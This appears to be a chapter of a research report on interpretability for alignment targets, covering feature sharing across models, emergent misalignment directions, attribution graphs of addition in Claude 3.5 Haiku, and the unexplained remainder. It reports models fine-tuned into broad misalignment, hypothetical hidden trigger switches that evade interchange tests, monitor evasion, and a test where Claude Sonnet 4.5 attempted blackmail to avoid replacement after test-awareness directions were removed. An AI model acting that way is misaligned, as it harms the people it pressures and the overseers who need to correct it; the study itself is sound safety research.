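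## Whether features found in one model exist in another

GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the indirect object task in broadly the same steps, using different heads. The honesty requirement also needs particular variables, which a developer has to find again in each new model. That would be easier if models shared features as well as steps. Two models could share a feature in three ways:

- **Same location.** The feature occupies the same layer, head or units in both models.
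- **Same direction after a learned map.** A map fitted to activations from both models turns one model's direction for the feature into the other's.
- **Same causal role.** Setting the feature has the same effects in both models.

The mover heads in GPT-2 medium copy names in one task and colours in another, so knowing a head's location is not enough to tell what it contributes. Backup heads do the same job as mover heads but sit in different locations.

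### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It has two parts:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns the layer's activations h into a much longer list of strengths z, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to 0. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by a direction (a column of W_dec) and sums the results to get ĥ, an approximate copy of h. Training makes the copy as close as possible while keeping z sparse. Some versions penalise the total strength, and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest. The directions form the dictionary, and researchers label each one by reading the passages in which it is active. The copy is never exact, so every dictionary leaves part of the activations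 unexplained.

A layer of two units shows why the dictionary may not be unique. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct them exactly with one entry at strength 5, while a dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two entries, at strengths 3 and 4, to do the same. The first is sparser on this input, but over millions of inputs many dictionaries might do about equally well.

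The order of entries in a dictionary is also arbitrary, so entry 12 in one dictionary may match entry 9,000 in another, or nothing at all. Researchers can compare entries from the same model by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing entries from different models this way requires a map between the models' units, because each direction is a list of weights on one model's own units.

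### Many dictionaries for one model

If a method does not find the same features twice in one model, its failure to find them in a second model is weak evidence that the second model lacks them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 entries, and the two differed only in their random starting weights, since both saw the same data in the same order. They then paired the entries of the two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

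The dictionaries for the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their entries. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of entries found in just one, which was still about 35% with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest available partner responded to fragments of longer words. An entry for adverbs such as "often" had a nearly identical partner. Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap, as did penalising total activation strength instead of using TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

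Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favourable results. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments.

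The unstable entries from different runs also spanned mostly the same region of the activation space. The runs seem to produce different directions within that region, much as two dictionaries can describe (3, 4) differently. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the descriptions, not the model. But the region is large: its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, and even unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably.

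When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply. This is better evidence that the stable entries reflect something the model learned. Automatically generated labels could still score well on the untrained model, so a convincing label does not show that a feature is real.

These results make a dictionary entry a poor basis for an alignment target. If a developer retrained the autoencoder, the entry for "this business plan is sound" could disappear, and the model would fail the target even though it had not changed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee the same features, so the entry could be lost even if the new dictionary worked as well as the old one. A dictionary is better used to suggest candidate variables, which experimenters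 can then test by intervention.

### Comparing separately trained models

Researchers can compare two models by stitching them, which means fitting a map from a layer of one model to a layer of the other, then running the second model on the translated activations. They can also train a single dictionary on both models, with each entry having one direction per model. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Junxuan Wang and colleagues used dictionaries in 2025 to identify corresponding features in language models with different architectures. But as with the untrained Pythia models, a flexible enough map can create the match itself, so successful stitching is convincing only if the map is simple and works on new kinds of input.

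Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, starts from a fixed list of concepts instead of a learned map. The concepts are programming constructs such as loops and imports, 58 in Python and 57 in Rust. The study compares two code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. For each construct, Wilam finds the neurons active whenever it occurs, then removes those also active when its keyword appears in a comment, a string or a variable name. The share of neurons that remains measures how much of the activity is specific to the concept rather than the word.

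The constructs ranked similarly in the two models by this measure, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But concept-specific activity peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that models universally represent the same things but differ in where and how they process them.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. The correlations show that the relative amounts of activity for each construct are similar in the models, not that the models encode it in the same way. Wilam also attributes these amounts to the ambiguity of each keyword, which is a property of the programming language, so two models could respond to it similarly while using quite different features. The difference in layers is more direct evidence against a shared location, but it relies on the same activation cut-off for both models, and their activations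 may differ in scale.

### Fine-tunes that became broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied safety case. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Other researchers then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. If all these models used the same internal direction, an alignment target could prohibit its influence in all of them.

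Anna Soligo and colleagues reported evidence in 2025 for a misalignment direction shared between models. They averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 between models in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data cut their misaligned answers by 90% and 78%.

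However, all these models were fine-tuned from a single released model, so they could have inherited the similarity from it, as humans and macaques inherited corresponding brain areas from a common ancestor. Nadaf's experiments support this explanation. In a model not yet fine-tuned to misbehave, Nadaf compared activations on the same text under prompts that described the speaker as reckless and as careful. The differences defined a small subspace. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. So fine-tuning seems to use a structure that the original model already had. But the evidence comes from one model, and the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have disabled more than misalignment.

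Models fine-tuned from the same base model do not necessarily share a direction either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models and a wider range of training data.

| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
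| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Directions were similar when both datasets consisted of advice or ordinary chat, but much less similar when one consisted of code, even if its content was the same. Removing the wrong direction could also make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

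Similar directions do not show that the same parts of the network produce the misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared parts in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and sports advice. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model along that fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Two random sets of five heads would have 0.07 heads in common on average.

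They then replaced the contributions of each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial model and from 42% to 11% for the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects.

In the test most relevant to a portable target, Haseeb and Tahir gave one fine-tune the outputs of three shared heads from another. On average, these outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is direct evidence that the heads have a shared causal role. But the test used only nine prompts, and the answers all came from the medical model. The three datasets also all consisted of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions, so a fine-tune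 on insecure code would have been a harder test.

### One model in eight languages

All languages inside one model share the same dictionary, so researchers can compare them without matching dictionaries. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied eight languages in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each language in every layer, they selected the five dictionary entries that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They measured the overlap between two languages' sets by dividing the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both sets. For example, two sets of five with three entries in common have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

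In early layers, the overlap between languages was below 0.10 in all three models. It rose in the middle layers, reaching 0.43 between German and Chinese in Gemma for the entries that predicted harmless responses. In the late layers, Llama's overlap for harmful responses fell to 0.08 or less, while Qwen's overlap was at its highest, with 0.60 between Indonesian and Vietnamese for harmless responses.

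English was the most isolated language in the late layers of every model. Its highest overlap with any other language was 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. The average similarities between directions were also low, at most 0.09, 0.10 and 0.25 respectively.

The figures may overstate the isolation, because an entry that ranks fifth in one language and sixth in another counts as unshared. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also cite work by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues in which a refusal direction found in English generalised to other languages. So a direction may have the same causal role in different languages even if their most predictive entries differ.

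High overlap can also be misleading. In another experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese entries for harmless responses from one layer and replaced those for harmful responses with the Chinese ones. Llama, whose Vietnamese and Chinese sets shared no entries, kept answering in Vietnamese, but in Qwen, whose sets were most alike, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. Qwen's entries evidently carried information about language as well as harm, so they would be a poor harm variable even though they are widely shared.

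In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) look for shared neurons instead of dictionary entries. They identify the neurons that respond to aggressive text in each of seven languages and keep only those common to all seven. They report that intervening on these neurons also makes responses safer in four other languages. However, their aggressive text came from an existing dataset and their non-aggressive text from a language model, so some of the neurons may respond to the source of the text instead of its aggression.

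### Reasons to expect convergence

These gaps in the evidence would matter less if there were a theoretical reason for all capable models to learn the same features. John Wentworth looks for such a reason in the physical world with his natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it. For instance, the positions of a gas's molecules affect distant objects almost entirely through a few summaries such as temperature and pressure. A learner with limited memory that needs to predict distant effects should therefore learn those summaries, whatever its architecture.

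The argument assumes that different learners need to predict the same effects. Total cholesterol can be an adequate summary for predicting one disease and useless for predicting another, so learners with different purposes might learn different variables. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in 2023 that Wentworth's theorems did not yet establish the main claims. Even if the hypothesis is true, we should expect capable models to learn both "what is true" and "what this user hopes to hear", because both are useful summaries of a conversation. That leaves open which of them determines the model's answer.

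In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger models are more likely to find representations that work for many, and that training favours simple solutions. Their argument assumes that different kinds of data reflect the same underlying reality, but text and images each contain information that the other lacks.

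Huh and colleagues measured which inputs a model represents as similar. Rotating a model's activation space leaves those similarities unchanged, so convergence on this measure is not evidence that features have the same location in different models. At most, it could support the hope that a learned map will match directions between them. Apparent convergence also depends on the method of comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale, though that may be due to the autoencoders rather than the models.

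*General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An algorithm can recover that model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals.

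An agent's choices can reveal such a model. For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We give an agent 100 pulls and let it choose between two goals, opening the door at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. It switches near k = 70, which reveals the probability it acts on.

The theorem assumes competence at many goals, so it does not cover a system that is good at one narrow job. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. A more basic limit is that the world model is derived from the agent's choices alone, so two agents with the same policy yield the same world model, however differently their networks are built. The result therefore concerns information available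 in behaviour and does not establish a shared location, direction or causal role inside the network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is an ambiguous term and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

### Which kind of sharing a target needs

A target for the honesty requirement only requires the representation of what a model computes to be true to play the same causal role in each model. The layer and direction of that representation can differ between models.

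The evidence for shared causal roles is encouraging but narrow. Two model families perform the indirect object task in the same broad steps, and in the Qwen fine-tunes, transplanted heads had similar effects on misaligned preferences. None of these experiments tests whether a safety-relevant feature plays the same role in independently trained models. The evidence for shared locations and shared safety-relevant directions comes mainly from models with a common ancestor, and even in those models the directions depend on the training data.

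A learned map can still save work. A developer could use it to carry a candidate truth variable from an old model to a new one, then check the candidate with interchange interventions. If the check fails, the developer can search the new model directly.

As with overly simple maps, relying on features found in earlier models is riskier when the target requires an influence to be absent. A developer who had seen misalignment only in models trained on bad advice might look for the same direction in a model trained on insecure code, find nothing and approve it, even though the new model was misaligned along a different direction. The absence of a familiar flattery direction would likewise not show that a model ignores what the user hopes to hear. Testers would also have to change the user's stated preferences while keeping the evidence fixed, and check whether the model's verdict changes, whatever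 the mechanism.

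## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the computation left unexplained

A developer who has found the right features in a new model still understands only part of what the model computes. One example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. Anthropic's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is one of the most detailed accounts of a calculation inside a commercial language model, but it leaves much of the computation unexplained.

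### Building an attribution graph

A language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers, process each position in the text separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features, most of which are inactive on any given token. A transcoder reproduces the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. Each transcoder feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

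Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which researchers study because its features are easier to interpret than the original units. For each prompt, they adjust it in two ways:

- They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original layer, to make up the difference.
- They hold the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations, at the values the original model gave them on that prompt.

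The input to each feature is then a sum. An earlier feature with activation a contributes a × w, where w is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph diagrams these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer. Suppose a feature receives 4 from one earlier feature, 2 from another and 1 from an error term. Its total input is 7, and the one seventh that comes from the error term is unexplained.

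A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group the remaining features by hand according to their role on that prompt.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that Haiku works out the size of the sum and its last digit in parallel:

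- For the size, some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60. They activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- For the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate of the size is enough. For instance, 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

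The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs such a step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature adds an amount for the first number, p(a), to an amount for the second, q(b), and is active if the total is above a threshold, which we can set to zero. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive, so the sum of all four amounts is positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four amounts, so at least one of them must be positive, and the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

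To test the account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of chosen groups of features. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The results are stronger evidence that the two routes are separate than they are for any detailed rule for combining them.

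The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one case, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the reversed signs, because the model uses the replacement feature for other sums.

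When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for this longer prompt showed the same two routes. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so it does not rule out a carrying step elsewhere, but the interventions produced no evidence of one.

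This matters for the honesty requirement because a developer might be tempted to ask a model why it praised a business plan. The model's explanation could imitate an honest adviser's reasoning well even if a different computation produced the verdict.

### Other accounts of addition

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described addition in other language models differently, as a "bag of heuristics" in which some neurons respond to ranges of numbers and others to remainders. Each neuron pushes the answer towards numbers that fit its rule. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku and traced how those heuristics feed into one another.

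In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found small subspaces in models that track a number's size and its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the models' performance. They interpret the models' method as a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition, with a separate calculation for each modulus.

Ameisen and colleagues think the accounts are largely compatible. But some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and waves do not describe them well. This could explain part of the error in Kantamneni and Tegmark's approximation.

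All three accounts fit the description "combine the approximate size of the sum with its remainders", but they differ on whether the computation uses waves and how its parts connect. The teams studied different models with different methods, and either may explain the disagreement. Finding out would require applying all three methods to one model and comparing the resulting predictions under the same interventions.

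### What the graph leaves out

With its error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on the prompt under study. The error terms make up any difference, however poor the features are, so the match does not show that the graph is right. The features alone do much worse. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller, 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder without error terms chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding those on which the original was most confident.

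The replacement model can also produce the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed the same features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

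In some cases, the error terms contain the computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace how it recognised the request as harmful. Unusual prompts like this are difficult for the transcoder, and they are also the kind that safety reviewers most need explained.

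Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another part of the computation unexplained. In one example, the model has to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War, labelled A, B and C. The graph shows information moving from option B to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to B, which is the step that selects the answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add those interactions to the graphs.

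Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that the method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. Finding no problem in a model would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

Grouping features by hand again raises the question of which level of abstraction to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders gave even narrower features. A researcher who wants a variable for "about to write *during*" has to assemble it from several features, and may need different ones for each prompt. An alignment target has to set a rule for this grouping in advance, as it does for the permitted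 maps.

### Defining the unexplained remainder

Let s be a network's internal state on some input, including its attention patterns. An alignment map re-describes s, without losing information, as a pair

s ↔ (z, u),

where z contains the coordinates that stand for variables of the algorithm and u contains everything else. The unexplained remainder is u, the part of the state that the map leaves unused. For an attribution graph, u includes the error terms, the features lost in pruning and any features to which the researchers assign no role.

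A large remainder is not necessarily a problem. In the hand-built network for comparing pairs, the whole second hidden layer is remainder, but in normal operation the first layer completely determines it. What matters is whether the remainder can change an output that the target is about. If y = F(z, u) is that output, the remainder is harmless when

F(z, u) = F(z, u′) for all values u and u′ that can occur with z.

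This is conditional irrelevance again, with z as the high-level variable.

Interchange interventions partly test this, because they combine z from one input with u from another. But they test only the remainders that occur in the sample, and an average score can hide rare failures. If a model and an algorithm agree in 99.9% of a million cases, they still disagree in 1,000, which might include every conversation in the sample with a user about to invest his life savings.

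### Three ways to fail through the remainder

A target can hold in the described part of a network and still fail in the whole network because of redundant copies of a variable. Suppose a model stores "the user hopes this plan is good" in three places, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each 0 or 1. It praises a plan if the evidence supports it or if at least two of the three copies are 1. Researchers find h₁, assign it to the hopes variable and leave the other two in the remainder. When they change h₁, the verdict stays the same because h₂ and h₃ still agree. The model passes a target that requires the hopes variable to have no effect, yet it praises every plan the user hopes is good.

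Anyone who gave this model an unsound plan from a hopeful user would see the problem in its answer. But a developer who trusted the internal test might not try this, or might try only prompts where the user expresses hope in obvious ways. The example resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small, except that here the copies are always active.

The remainder can also contain a path that is active only on unusual inputs. Let g be a switch that is 0 in every test conversation. The verdict follows the evidence when g is 0 but follows the user's hopes when g is 1, perhaps because the user says he has already signed the contract. Every interchange intervention in the test gives the right result, because no test input sets g to 1.

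If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, testers would need about 300,000 conversations. Even without deliberate sabotage, training could leave such a switch behind if the trigger was too rare for the error to be corrected.

Finally, an error can be small on average but change the outcome in a few cases. Suppose the described part of a network gives each plan a score of 3 if the model computes it to be sound and −3 if not, and the model praises plans whose final score is above zero. In 9,999 of 10,000 conversations, the undescribed part adds nothing. In the other one, it adds 10 to the score of an unsound plan, raising it to 7. The average squared error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, compared with an average squared score of 9. By this measure, the description captures about 99.9% of the computation that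 determines the verdict, but it misses the only case in which the model flatters someone. A worst-case measure would reveal this failure because it occurs in the sample.

### Outside the J-space

A study from July 2026 makes it possible to compare described and undescribed parts of the state in a large model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the state affect the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

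J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer).

Combining J with the weights that turn the final state into words gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The J-space is the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Any state is the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

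The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it often had a large effect. On a prompt about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues also tested 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For each question, they used another method to find a direction for the intermediate concept, then split that direction into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part produced the answer for the new concept on 61% of questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when they prevented the J-space from changing in response. So the share of variation that a description captures is a poor guide to how much of the computation it captures.

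Other tasks bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the words of the question that followed. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

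This swap did not change the passage, so the model may have taken the language directly from it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Models can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some record of each line's character count. Gurnee and colleagues replaced recorded counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position. When asked how long the line was, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before.

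Addition seems to happen both inside and outside the J-space. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space in the right order, followed by the answer, 49. But swapping the directions for number words often did not change the results of other tasks. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space. Another is that the directions for number words do not match how it represents those numbers.

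A target defined over the J-space could therefore cover what a model reports but miss what it does automatically. If a model flattered people often enough in training, flattery might become as automatic as breaking lines. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for misaligned behaviour in general, and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. The method also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name.

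In one of their experiments, a variable missing from an obvious description affected behaviour. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 runs. They then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. But a causal model with only "this would be wrong" and "refuse" as its variables would have left out one reason why the model never blackmailed the executive in the original runs.

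### Measuring the remainder

The simplest way to measure the unexplained computation is to test how well the described part performs by itself, but this can underestimate how much is left. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a network that best reproduces the full model's output at a given size. They found that a small part, mostly in early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A description that gets the most likely answer right may therefore leave most of the network's computation unexamined.

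Studies of autoencoders suggest that their error is more than noise. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's copy disturbed its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Later that year, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the activations could predict about half of the error. If transcoders behave similarly, Haiku's error terms are more important than their size suggests. These studies help researchers improve their dictionaries, but they don't show whether a particular error contains something dangerous.

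Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests the unexplained computation more directly. Researchers use their hypothesis to specify which details of a network's internal state should not matter, replace those details with values from other inputs, and measure how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not fall.

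The miswired copy of the pair-comparison network shows how this works. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ encode only whether the left pair matches, and h₃ and h₄ only whether the right pair matches. To test this, we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on a random input whose left pair has the same match status, and do the same for h₃ and h₄ with the right pair. The original network still answers every input correctly. In the copy, h₁ and h₂ compare the first and third objects, so the replacement makes their values random. The same happens to h₃ and h₄, and the copy's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

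A scrubbing test of Haiku's addition could run 36 + 59, replacing the last-digit features with those from 16 + 29 and everything without an assigned role with its counterpart from an unrelated sum. If the account were complete, the model would still answer 95. The published interventions are a weaker test because they change chosen groups of features without randomising the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse.

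Scrubbing would expose the redundant copies of the user's hopes if the sample included hopeful users with unsound plans, because randomising the copies would change some verdicts. It would miss a switch that no sampled input turns on. The usual score is also an average, so changes that improve some answers could hide changes that make others worse.

### Proofs and alarms

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The crudest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which soon becomes impractical. Even a network that picks the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 16.8 million inputs. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers trained on this kind of task to write shorter proofs. An explanation lets a proof treat many inputs together, but the proof must also allow for the worst that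 the unexplained parts could do. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

A compact proof therefore puts a number on the unexplained remainder, but that number is often too large to be useful. Suppose the described part of a network gives the right verdict a lead of 3, and 100 unexplained parts can each shift the lead by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way. The total is then 10, which exceeds the lead, so the proof cannot guarantee the verdict. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identified the accumulation of such structureless errors as a main obstacle to compact proofs. Nobody has come close to a useful proof of this kind for a model like Haiku.

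Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require developers to bound every possible case in advance. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in 2022. Developers start with a set of inputs on which they trust the model and describe how it produces its outputs on them. When the model is in use, a detector flags any new output that seems to be produced differently, even if the output looks normal.

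This works for the switch that is 0 in every test conversation. The detector would only have to register that the switch is now 1 and affects the verdict, without any interpretation of what the switch means. But it would not flag the redundant copies if they were already active on the trusted inputs, because it would treat them as part of the normal mechanism. The quality of the trusted set therefore matters as much as that of the detector.

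False alarms are a practical difficulty. If 10 conversations in a million activate the switch and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, reviewers will have to check about 10,000 alarms to find those 10. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce their work, but it might then miss the switch. Prompts optimised to evade monitors for harmful output might also evade such a detector.

For the honesty requirement, a developer could scrub the remainder before release and run an anomaly detector after release. The developer would then have to specify in the target how much influence the remainder may have and what happens after an alarm, such as whether the model withholds its verdict until someone has reviewed it.

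## Training or editing a network to have a chosen causal structure

All the cases so far involve looking for a structure in a finished network. A developer could also try to create the structure, either by training a network to follow a chosen algorithm or by editing a network that already works.

### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training, which uses interchange interventions to change a network instead of only testing it:

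1. Researchers write an algorithm for the task as a causal model.
2. They assign each variable to a part of the network, such as a block of units in one layer.
3. They swap one variable's part between two inputs and make the matching swap in the algorithm, whose output is the target answer.
4. They adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target answer.
5. They mix these trials with ordinary training on the task.

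These methods change the network's weights and keep the map fixed, unlike distributed alignment search, which fits the map to a fixed network. The map therefore cannot be adjusted to supply a procedure that the network lacks.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate one update on a network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its hidden units hold

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂,
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The researchers want h₁ to stand for x₁ and h₂ for x₂, so they take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy h₁ across. The algorithm predicts "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. A single update raises the two large weights by about 0.05 each and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. Every swap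 then gives the predicted answer, and the four ordinary answers stay the same.

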